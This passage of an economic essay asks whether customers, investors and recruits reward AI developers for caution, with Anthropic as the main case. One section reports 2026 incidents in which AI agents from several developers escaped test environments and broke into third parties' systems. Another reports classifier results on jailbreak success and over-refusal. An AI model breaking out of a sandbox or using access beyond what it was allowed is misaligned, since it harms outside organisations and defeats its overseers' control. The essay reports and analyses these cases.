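The publicity would have helped even if nobody had cared about the restrictions. In June, about a fifth of American AI users still had not heard of Claude, while almost everyone knew ChatGPT. Any front-page story can help a product that is less well known than its quality deserves. Some people may also have downloaded Claude because they disliked the president, and might have supported any company he attacked.

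Zou's survey, conducted four months later, suggests that the effect on the wider public was modest. Claude was still far behind as people's main assistant, and people who didn't use it still trusted it less than non-users of ChatGPT or Gemini trusted those assistants. The trust comparison is flawed because the people most impressed by the dispute may have started using Claude and so no longer counted as non-users. Surveying the same people in January and June would have avoided this problem.

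The dispute also cannot explain much of Anthropic's growth at the time. Consumers supplied about 20 per cent of its revenue in late 2025, or roughly $0.4 billion of the $2.04 billion it earned in the fourth quarter. Even if consumer revenue doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and the dispute caused the entire increase, the extra $0.4 billion would be about 15 per cent of the $2.7 billion rise in quarterly revenue. The true share must be lower, because the government broke with Anthropic only about a month before the quarter ended.

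### Customers after the agent incidents

SUCCESS's *How to Vet an AI Vendor After 3 Frontier AI Failures* (2026) reports that three developers disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had compromised three organisations, which it blamed on a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. Meta later confirmed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had compromised another company's system because of a test set-up error.

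The victims were third parties, but customers also had reason to worry for their own sake, because an agent that breaks out of a test environment might do something similar inside a customer's network. If customers choose developers for their safety, they should have moved away from the ones whose agents caused the most trouble.

OpenAI's sales grew faster in the third quarter while Anthropic's growth slowed, which gives no sign that customers choose a developer for its safety. OpenAI's price cuts and new models, along with Anthropic's data-retention rule, may have hidden some losses from OpenAI's break-ins, but a very large loss is unlikely. Customers also had little basis for choosing between the two companies on safety, because Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins within weeks of OpenAI's.

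Customers seem to have become more careful with agents in general. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported on two VentureBeat surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July, 75 per cent said they let agents make some changes to live systems with automated checks but no human review, or were preparing to allow this within a year. In August, 56 per cent said the same.

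Whether chance could explain the drop depends on the sample sizes. With 100 respondents in each survey, chance would rarely produce a drop of more than 13 points, but with 50 in each, it could produce one of 18. The August respondents may also have come from more cautious industries. Even if the drop is real, companies could have lost confidence after trouble with their own agents rather than after reading about Hugging Face.

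In a September 2026 survey of 3,221 executives in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, four in five said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership within the past year (Market Business News, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). Of those organisations, 40 per cent had changed their AI governance policy in response. IBM, which sells AI governance services, paid for the survey. If most companies keep the same policy after an incident of their own, few are likely to change supplier because of an incident at another company.

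Customers worried about agents can also protect themselves without choosing a more careful developer, by limiting what an agent may do and having an employee approve important changes. Those precautions work with any developer's model, and the customer pays for them. They may reduce sales of agents across the industry, but they don't move business from careless developers to careful ones.

Contracts could change this. The National Law Review's *“Rogue” AI Agents* advises buyers to demand audit rights, prompt notice of incidents, and liability terms that match the risk. If a developer had to compensate a customer for any harm its agent caused, including damage to outsiders for which the customer was legally responsible, each break-in would cost the developer money. Customers acting only in their own interest would then help pay to protect third parties. Catastrophic risk would remain a problem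 because no company could pay for the damage.

### When safety research improves the product

Amodei's claim that businesses want safe models offers a more optimistic view of who pays for safety. If Anthropic's safety work and its products have the "synergies" he described to Fortune, research meant to reduce catastrophic risk also produces better models, and customers pay for those whether or not they care about the risk.

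Training on human feedback, the method that Ouyang and colleagues tested at OpenAI, is the strongest example. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this training improved their larger models' results on almost all the language tests they used, so the alignment tax on those models was negative, although small models lost some ability.

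Research on steerability, meaning how reliably a model follows instructions about its behaviour, can also serve both commercial and safety purposes. A business wants its customer-service agent to keep to company policy even when a customer tries to talk it into something else. A developer that wants its models to refuse to help build weapons needs them to resist persuasion too.

The two purposes can also conflict. Bai and colleagues found that training a model to be harmless often made it less helpful, because the safest reply to a risky question is to refuse. Customers will pay for a model that follows their instructions, but a model that always did so would also obey a criminal, so protecting other people sometimes requires a model to disobey.

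Even where the synergies are real, they help a careful developer less than they first appear to. The following figures for how four safety measures affect yearly growth are invented.

| Measure | Careful developer | Profit-seeking rival |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | +6 points | +6 points |
| Research on steerability | +2 points | +2 points |
| Extra testing before release | −1 point | not adopted |
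| Refusing a profitable class of customer | −4 points | not adopted |
| Total | +3 points | +8 points |

The careful developer's safety programme would add 3 points a year to its growth, but the developer would still grow 5 points a year more slowly than the rival, which has adopted only the profitable measures. Research that improves the product reduces the total alignment tax, and may make it negative. But it does not reduce the competitive disadvantage, which comes entirely from the measures that a profit-seeking rival would leave out.

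A careful developer can avoid this if it finds profitable methods first and its rivals are slow to copy them. If only the careful developer in the example trained its models on human feedback, it would grow 1 point a year faster than its rival despite the cost of its other measures. Once the rival copied the method, the careful developer would again lose 5 points a year and would need another discovery to offset the loss.

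Training on human feedback spread to every major developer within a few years. Anthropic's lead in coding has lasted longer, though the company now faces cheaper competition from OpenAI's Codex.

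## Funding and hiring

To stay at the frontier, a developer needs satisfied customers, investors to pay for the next model, and researchers to build it. A reputation for caution could put off investors and researchers, since a company that might pause its work threatens their returns and ambitions. The same reputation could also attract investors who worry about AI and researchers who want to make it safer.

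### Money from people worried about AI

Anthropic raised its first outside money largely from people who worried about AI. In May 2021, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longstanding donor to research on existential risk, led a $124 million round. In April 2022, the company raised another $580 million, most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried was the best-known backer of effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as a threat to human survival.

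These investors probably rewarded Anthropic's concern for safety. Cohere, which former Google researchers founded in 2019 to sell language models to businesses, had raised only about $170 million by then. But Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-3, so some investors would have backed them whatever they said about safety.

The two rounds brought in $704 million, about 0.5 per cent of the $141 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic had raised by October 2026. But Anthropic had almost nothing to sell at the time of the two rounds and could not have trained a competitive model without that money.

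FTX, one of Anthropic's most mission-minded owners, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers. In 2024, FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion to investors looking for a return, including an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund and the trading firm Jane Street.

Anthropic had refused to let Saudi Arabia buy some of its shares, citing national security. In July 2025, Amodei told staff in a memo that the company would seek money from Gulf states even though dictators would profit from it, because staying at the frontier without that money would be much harder. Qatar's sovereign fund joined the next funding round. Anthropic gave up a restriction on its funding for fear of falling behind, which is an example of selection among practices in the capital market.

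### Whether valuations include a premium for safety

From 2023, most of Anthropic's funding came from Google, Amazon and large investment funds. If these investors valued safety for its own sake, they should have paid more per dollar of revenue for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists the 2025 valuations below, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) gives the May 2026 valuation, when Anthropic raised $65 billion. OpenAI's valuation is from Ubirata Online. The revenue column uses Anthropic's run rate for its private rounds, and four times the latest quarter's revenue for OpenAI and for Anthropic's listing.

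| Date | Developer | Valuation | Annual pace of revenue | Valuation per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $61.5 billion | about $2 billion | $31 |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $183 billion | just over $5 billion | about $37 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $380 billion | $14 billion | $27 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion | about $23 billion | $37 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $965 billion | $47 billion | $21 |
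| November 2026 (offer price) | Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | $22 |

Between March 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixteenfold while its revenue rose more than twentyfold. Revenue growth is enough to explain the whole increase in valuation, and an investor with no interest in safety would have had good reason to pay the higher price.

The comparison with OpenAI shows no premium for safety either. Investors valued OpenAI at 37 times its revenue in March 2026 and Anthropic at 21 times its revenue in May. Restating OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's accounting method might lower its multiple to about 27, still above Anthropic's. Anthropic was also growing faster, which should have raised its multiple.

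The gap is only weak evidence that investors penalised safety. Anthropic's run rate had more than tripled between February and May, and investors may have doubted that such growth would last. The government had also designated the company a supply-chain risk at the end of February. That may have worried investors, but they still raised the valuation to two and a half times its earlier level in three months.

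### The November 2026 listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal, the company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but found enough demand to sell about 980 million at $83. That raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, then the largest listing on record.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, up 34 per cent, a larger jump than SpaceX's 11 per cent (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). But a first-day jump mainly shows that the banks set the offer price too low, and is little evidence of why people wanted the shares.

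SpaceX, which owns xAI, was worth about $1.77 trillion at its offer price, though its rockets and satellites may have accounted for most of that. At the least, investors were willing to put very large sums into both a company with a reputation for careful AI development and one without it.

Anthropic's new shareholders also accepted little control. The seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Investors who feared that the founders might sacrifice profit for safety could have demanded a lower price. But investors have accepted founder control at many technology companies, including Meta, so accepting it at Anthropic doesn't show that they wanted a safeguard.

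The day before trading began, a group of scientists signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", but the shares still rose. Investors either disagreed, already knew of the criticism, or did not think safety would affect their returns.

Safe Superintelligence is a better test of whether investors will pay for caution, because it raised its $7 billion with no sales to attract them. However, Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in 2025 before releasing a product, and safety was not its main pitch. Both companies had a famous founder from OpenAI, which could explain the money. Safe Superintelligence raised more than three times as much, but two companies are too few to show whether its promise of safety made the difference.

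### Investors that also sell computing power

Amazon and Google bought shares in Anthropic and also sell it the computing power it depends on. Much of the money they invested therefore returns to them as payment for data centres and chips, which critics call circular financing.

Press accounts of the Form S-1 put Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $13 billion or $18 billion. Google has invested about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $114.5 billion with Google by 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. If Anthropic buys less than it promised Amazon, it must pay the difference, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*.

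A supplier's investment in a company is weak evidence of what the supplier thinks the company is worth. Suppose a cloud provider buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer spends the money on the provider's data centres instead of a competitor's. If the provider keeps 30 per cent of that as profit, it has paid a net $7 billion for the shares. If the shares are worth $7 billion, the provider breaks even, while an ordinary investor who paid the same price would lose $3 billion.

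In Anthropic's case, the purchases are several times larger than the investment. If Amazon also earned 30 per cent on $110 billion of computing, its profit would be $33 billion, more than it had invested by either account. Amazon could therefore expect an overall profit even if it thought Anthropic's shares were worthless, as long as Anthropic could pay its bills.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also earn fees by selling Claude to their own cloud customers, a channel that brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. They had several reasons to back a fast-growing developer, none of which required them to care about its caution.

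The conditions on Amazon's and Google's funding of Anthropic are more informative than the amounts. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Because these terms reward growth, a safety measure that delayed a model and lowered sales could also delay Anthropic's access to capital, making the measure more expensive than the lost sales alone.

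Baker (2026), in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, argues that investment from Amazon and Google, two large, established companies, also made other investors more willing to fund Anthropic. If so, Anthropic's later rounds were not independent evidence of investors' confidence in the company, let alone in its safety.

Circular financing was most important while Anthropic's sales were small. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that the company spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, so sales could cover at most half of that bill. A year later, the bill was 55 per cent of revenue, and sales could cover all of it.

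Investors with no computing to sell have also invested heavily. Amazon and Google account for at most $41 billion of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October 2026. At the listing, chipmakers and cloud companies bought $26 billion of shares in a separate private sale, while the public offering raised $81.3 billion. Circular financing therefore cannot explain all of the demand for Anthropic's shares. But the later investors joined after Anthropic's sales had risen sharply, so they were probably responding to that growth.

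Outsiders cannot trace all of these arrangements. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 supply, investment and hosting relationships, only four of which were named in both the prospectus and the partner's filings. Amazon and Anthropic also reported values for the same notes that differed by $15.7 billion, so the dollar value of Amazon's stake is uncertain.

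### Safety as an asset and as a liability

Some investors describe safety as an asset. InterCapital listed Anthropic's public benefit status, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and its published safety research among the things that set Claude apart, because they appeal to regulated industries. Since this argument is about sales, it gives investors a reason to support visible signs of care that reassure a bank or hospital, but not precautions that customers never see.

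Anthropic warns in its filing that failing to manage the risks of AI could damage its brand and its results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports that an incident at any frontier developer could also hurt Anthropic by leading to a public backlash and new regulation. Shareholders therefore have some financial interest in the caution of Anthropic's rivals as well as its own.

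Anthropic also lists its caution as a business risk in the filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection. However, risk sections list almost anything that could go wrong, and Anthropic's was 93 pages, more than twice as long as SpaceX's.

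Mowshowitz identified the core business plan in Anthropic's IPO filing as using its models to speed up the development of better ones, and said the company claimed it would lose to rivals if this failed. In *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, who teaches management at the University of Pennsylvania, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

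Anthropic has raised more money than almost any company in history, so investors have almost certainly not punished the safety brand severely. Its investors in 2021 and 2022 probably rewarded the brand. For later rounds, the evidence is too weak to show whether investors applied a modest penalty or a modest reward. If caution had reduced the May 2026 valuation by 10 per cent, the discount would have been about $107 billion. Nobody could have detected it, because analysts' estimates of Anthropic's value in the weeks around the listing ranged from $144 billion to well over $1 trillion.

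### Who stays and who changes employer

The most widely cited figures on hiring come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that used public LinkedIn profiles to calculate the share of employees still at each company two years after joining. Anthropic kept 80 per cent, Google DeepMind 78, OpenAI 67 and Meta as a whole 64. The employees had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

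Anthropic was small then. If the figure covers 150 people, Anthropic's lead over DeepMind amounts to three employees. The 13-point lead over OpenAI is less likely to be due to chance, but OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, which may have led some people to leave. LinkedIn profiles can also be wrong or out of date.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. SignalFire did not say whether it had adjusted these ratios for the companies' sizes. If DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at each company were equally likely to move to the other, DeepMind would lose five engineers to Anthropic for each one it gained, even though engineers overall had no preference for Anthropic.

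The OpenAI ratio is the more useful of the two, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both fast-growing start-ups that paid their staff partly in shares. SignalFire attributed Anthropic's advantage to its culture, the autonomy it gave researchers, flexible work and engineers' fondness for Claude. It did not mention safety, although employees who praise a company's culture may partly mean its mission.

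Companies can have high retention without a safety brand. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* named Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the leaders in keeping engineers. In August 2026, according to the Thai news site RYT9, the president of the recruitment firm Christian & Timbers ranked the American technology companies that were hardest to hire from. Anthropic came first and OpenAI second, but xAI was third and Palantir, a defence contractor, was fourth.

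SignalFire (2026) did not update its retention figures for AI developers, but it found that their mix of staff had come to resemble that of large technology companies, with sizeable sales, legal and finance departments. Newer data from the research firm Zeki Data, reported by Fortune (2026), showed OpenAI and Anthropic gaining engineers while DeepMind and, to some extent, Meta lost them. OpenAI's gains would be surprising if safety were the main attraction.

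The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated Anthropic's median length of service at only about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). That sounds like high turnover, but rapid hiring produces the same result. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the past year, up from $1.4 million. Dividing Anthropic's total revenue by these figures suggests that its staff grew from about 2,000 to 5,300. In a company growing steadily at that rate, with no departures at all, median service would be:

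ln 2 / ln(5,300/2,000) = 0.71 years

That is between eight and nine months, so Kedrosky's estimate is no evidence that people were leaving.

### Safety researchers who left OpenAI

The best evidence that a safety brand attracts staff comes from people who work on safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic the same month. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic that August and said he wanted to concentrate on alignment. Both men could have worked almost anywhere in the industry.

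Anthropic did not attract or keep everyone who left OpenAI. Sutskever, who had led the same team as Leike, founded Safe Superintelligence. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on preparing for advanced AI, left the industry to speak more freely. Schulman stayed at Anthropic for only about six months, then joined Thinking Machines Lab.

Researchers who once held safety posts do not always choose their next employer for its caution. Lilian Weng, who had led OpenAI's safety systems team, left the company in late 2024 and helped found Thinking Machines Lab. In July 2026, she returned to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) noted that she was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year.

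Staff have left Anthropic too. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team, resigned with an open letter. He warned that the world was in peril and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including inside the company. One resignation among thousands of employees is weak evidence of how many staff shared his doubts. It evidently didn't trouble investors, since Anthropic closed its $30 billion round days later.

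### The mission and the value of the shares

OODA Loop reported that in the summer of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg tried to hire leading researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic for Meta, often approaching them himself. OpenAI's Sam Altman said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was unwilling to match such pay. If his researchers stayed for much less than Meta would have paid them, the difference would measure how much they valued Anthropic's mission and other attractions.

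Of the 11 recruits Zuckerberg announced at the end of June, seven came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. But OpenAI was a much larger company. If it had three times as many suitable researchers as Anthropic, at most one of those eight recruits would come from Anthropic by chance about 37 per cent of the time.

Staying at Anthropic also proved very profitable. An employee with $5 million in shares at the March 2025 valuation had about $78 million on paper by May 2026, before allowing for dilution (the reduction in each share's stake when a company issues more shares). People who rejected Meta's money may have expected gains like these. Earlier recruits saw proportionally larger gains. Exame calculated in *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) that $100,000 of shares granted in 2023 had become about $23 million.

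Many of Anthropic's recruits in 2026 had no particular connection with safety. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) lists, among others, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins. Two more researchers followed Jumper from Google within days. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the design behind most language models, left Google for OpenAI in the same month. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock* reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were using their planned stock market listings to attract staff.

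According to Exame, researchers also want computing power and a say in what a company builds. A developer at the frontier can offer more of both. Anthropic's mission may have helped it reach the frontier by attracting good early staff, but after that, its research, products and share price would have attracted people even if it had never mentioned safety.

A safety brand probably helps a developer recruit safety researchers, but its effect on other hires is unclear. Anthropic has hired so successfully that its caution cannot have deterred many engineers. However, rising share prices and good research also attract recruits, so a small effect of the brand in either direction would be hard to detect. Data on job offers would help, especially on rejected offers and the pay they included.

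Amodei has worried that new recruits come for the money instead of the mission. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* cites a report that Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Candidates who want the job have a reason to say they would accept that outcome. Base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for senior software engineers make the job attractive even to people who don't care about the mission.

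Hiring can change what a workforce will tolerate even if no employee changes their mind. Suppose 400 of a developer's 500 employees would give up their shares for the sake of safety, and the developer then hires 4,800 more people, 30 per cent of whom would do the same. The proportion willing to give up their shares falls from 80 to about 35 per cent. At Anthropic this could affect decisions directly, because employees can vote on certain matters and, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, can join the founders to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

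## What safety measures have cost the firms that took them

Anthropic's past sacrifices for safety are better evidence of its priorities than its interview questions, and they can be used to estimate *c*, the cost of care in the growth equation. Since 2022, Anthropic has held back finished models, turned away paying customers and refused terms the US military wanted. OpenAI has also delayed models.

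Some of the losses that follow a safety decision should not be counted in *c*. If a developer stops training because its model has just broken into another company's systems, the break-in caused the loss, and a developer with little interest in safety might have to stop too. It also matters who imposes the loss. Customers who leave because a model refuses too many requests are part of the market that the selection argument describes, but an official who bans the model is using a power that customers don't have.

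Most of the available estimates come from Anthropic, which has an interest in appearing willing to make sacrifices.

### Holding back finished models

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company kept the chatbot private because it wanted to test it further and feared setting off a race between developers. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that when Anthropic began to offer Claude, it did so only to users it had approved. The general public did not get access until Claude 2, in July 2023.

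Amodei later told the investor Nikhil Kamath that the decision had been commercially very expensive and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. He gave no dollar figure, but the loss could have been large for a company of Anthropic's size. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was $3.7 billion, and if an early release had earned Anthropic a tenth of that, its revenue would have almost doubled, from $386 million to $756 million.

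Anthropic might also have gained very little. It had raised only about $700 million by then, and a popular free chatbot would have used a lot of computing power. ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, so a cautious rival could not have known what it was giving up. Anthropic later concentrated on business customers, who now supply most of its revenue, and the delay may have unintentionally helped to push it towards this better market.

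In April 2026, Anthropic again withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because it considered the model dangerously good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to selected organisations through a programme called Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems first. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that the company extended the programme in June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

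Anthropic's run rate grew from $30 billion in early April to $47 billion in May, according to company announcements collected by AllMind, while most customers could not buy Mythos, its most capable model. Anthropic could evidently afford to hold Mythos back, but these figures do not show how much more it would have sold otherwise.

A shortage of computing power could make the true cost of restricting Mythos very small. If Mythos needed five times as much computing per request as an older model and sold for five times the price, a developer with no spare capacity would earn the same from either model and lose no immediate revenue by restricting Mythos. Anthropic was short of capacity in 2026 and might have had to ration a large new model even if the model had been harmless.

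The restriction used up some of Anthropic's lead over its rivals. The company expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and feared they might release them without similar safeguards. It launched Fable 5, which ordinary customers could buy, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview. If its forecast was right, those two months were between a sixth and a third of its lead.

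### What misuse classifiers cost to run

Anthropic has published much better measurements of the cost of its misuse classifiers. These are separate AI systems that check what users ask and what a model answers, and block exchanges that could help someone build a weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and his colleagues, describes the original version. They wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, used a language model to generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples.

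In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers reduced the success rate of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also increased the computing needed to answer customers by 23.7 per cent, and the model refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic described a version that needs less computing. It runs a quick check on every exchange and uses a more computationally demanding classifier only when that check finds something suspicious. Anthropic reported that the system added about 1 per cent to computing and refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests.

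The difference is large at Anthropic's current size. The Indian Express reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If half of that, about $4.5 billion, went to answering customers and the classifiers had to check every exchange, the newer version would have added $45 million in costs. The original would have added about $1.06 billion, which is more than the company's operating loss of $693 million for the period.

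Refusals are cheaper if each one costs Anthropic only the price of that request. On its revenue of $16.3 billion for the same six months, Anthropic would have lost $62 million at the original refusal rate and $8 million at the later one. The loss could be higher, because a customer whose harmless work is blocked several times may move to another developer. Anthropic's measurements cover computing and refusals, not how many customers left.

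A developer considering this safeguard in early 2025 might have rejected it as too expensive, but a year of research then removed most of the cost. Because Anthropic published its methods, a rival could now adopt a similar safeguard for much less than Anthropic spent developing it. Such imitation would help the race to the top, but it would leave Anthropic with no lasting advantage from its research.

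### Customers whom Anthropic turned away

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies that were more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China and other countries it does not serve. It already refused customers inside China, but Chinese groups had been able to buy Claude through subsidiaries abroad. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In a February 2026 statement about the Pentagon dispute, Amodei said the company had given up "several hundred million dollars".

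If those phrases mean $200 million to $400 million a year, the ban cost Anthropic 4 to 8 per cent of its run rate at the time, just over $5 billion. Both figures come from the company, and Amodei had an obvious reason to mention a patriotic sacrifice while he was arguing with the military.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 48 per cent in the next quarter, to about $2.04 billion. Without the ban, it might have grown by 51 to 55 per cent, but demand for its coding tools could easily have hidden that difference. The ban also made it harder for Chinese developers to distil Anthropic's models, so part of the cost was for ordinary product protection rather than safety.

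Anthropic has been slower to give up revenue from customers who break its rules. According to The Indian Express, the company estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies or commercial terms. It kept earning money from them while it investigated, then restricted or blocked their access.

That proportion of $33.24 billion in revenue is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, several times the stated cost of the China ban. Anthropic did not forgo this money, so the figure is an estimate of what stricter enforcement might cost in future. It is too high an estimate for safety alone, because some of these customers broke commercial terms without endangering anyone, and others might have stayed and followed the rules if Anthropic had caught them sooner. The company expects the proportion to fall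 as enforcement improves, and says it is uncertain how much its growth will suffer.

### The price of refusing the Pentagon

The Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, including the mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic ruled out. Anthropic sued in March 2026 after the supply-chain designation, and its executives described the expected damage in court filings.

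Business Standard's *Anthropic says Pentagon blacklisting could hit sales, harm reputation* reports that the company expected to lose more than $150 million a year from existing and anticipated contracts with the department. This is a reasonable estimate of the market cost of the refusal, because a customer that dislikes a product's restrictions can buy another one. The loss was about 1 per cent of Anthropic's $14 billion revenue run rate in February.

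The designation threatened much more revenue because it also applied to military contractors. Anthropic had expected its public-sector business to bring in more than $500 million a year, and its executives said this could "shrink substantially or disappear altogether" if contractors cut ties.

Private customers also grew nervous. A partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue. The dispute disrupted talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million, one customer paused a $15 million contract, and another halved its $10 million contract. These examples add up to about $300 million, although some of the talks may have resumed.

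Anthropic executives' broadest estimate was that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". They based it on how likely they thought each customer was to interpret the ban as broadly as possible. They were also asking a court to stop the damage, which gave them a reason to make it look large. A few days earlier, Amodei had tried to reassure customers. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei apologises for internal memo criticising Trump* reports that he told journalists the designation did not affect the "vast majority" of customers, because it covered only the use of Claude in the department's own contracts.

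Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the next quarter. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO* reports that government contracts made up less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue. Losing the whole $500 million would have cost the company only 0.7 per cent of its sales at their third-quarter pace.

The dispute could still have cost Anthropic billions of dollars in sales without outsiders noticing, because its revenue was growing so quickly and unevenly. If fourth-quarter sales only match those of the third, Anthropic's revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion. A $3 billion loss from the dispute would mean that revenue was about 6 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. The dispute also attracted consumers to Claude, which offset some of the loss.

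The courts also reduced the damage. AllMind records that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, less than a month after the designation. Anthropic's later sales therefore reflect a partly blocked penalty, and a company that lost in court at once might have suffered much more.

### Government penalties as a form of selection

Alchian's argument applies whether customers or officials cause a firm's losses, so governments can select against careful developers too. Competition among developers makes this easier, because a department loses little by punishing one firm's refusal if another capable firm will accept its terms. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. If every leading developer had refused, the Pentagon would have had to accept the restrictions or do without the best models.

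By June, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). It also said it would no longer depend on a single supplier. With several suppliers, it can replace any developer that refuses a particular use, so a careful developer's next refusal will have less influence on how the military uses AI.

A penalty against one firm can also deter others. Suppose a rival with $10 billion in revenue is considering a similar restriction that would cost it a $100 million contract. If it also sees a one-in-five chance of a designation that would cost it 10 per cent of its revenue, the expected cost rises from $100 million to $300 million. The rival might then drop the idea, and no loss would appear in its accounts.

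The courts still haven't settled how far US officials can go in imposing such penalties. Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. But on 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation under a different law. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority reasoned that restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude had already stopped it from doing some tasks that government users wanted, so the department could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage".

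On this reasoning, Anthropic's restrictions counted against it because they worked. A developer that promised similar limits but could not enforce them would have given the department less reason to worry. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, objecting that a contractor would now have to agree to the defence secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. She thought Congress had written the law to deal with dangers such as foreign sabotage, not a US company that openly built safety restrictions into its products.

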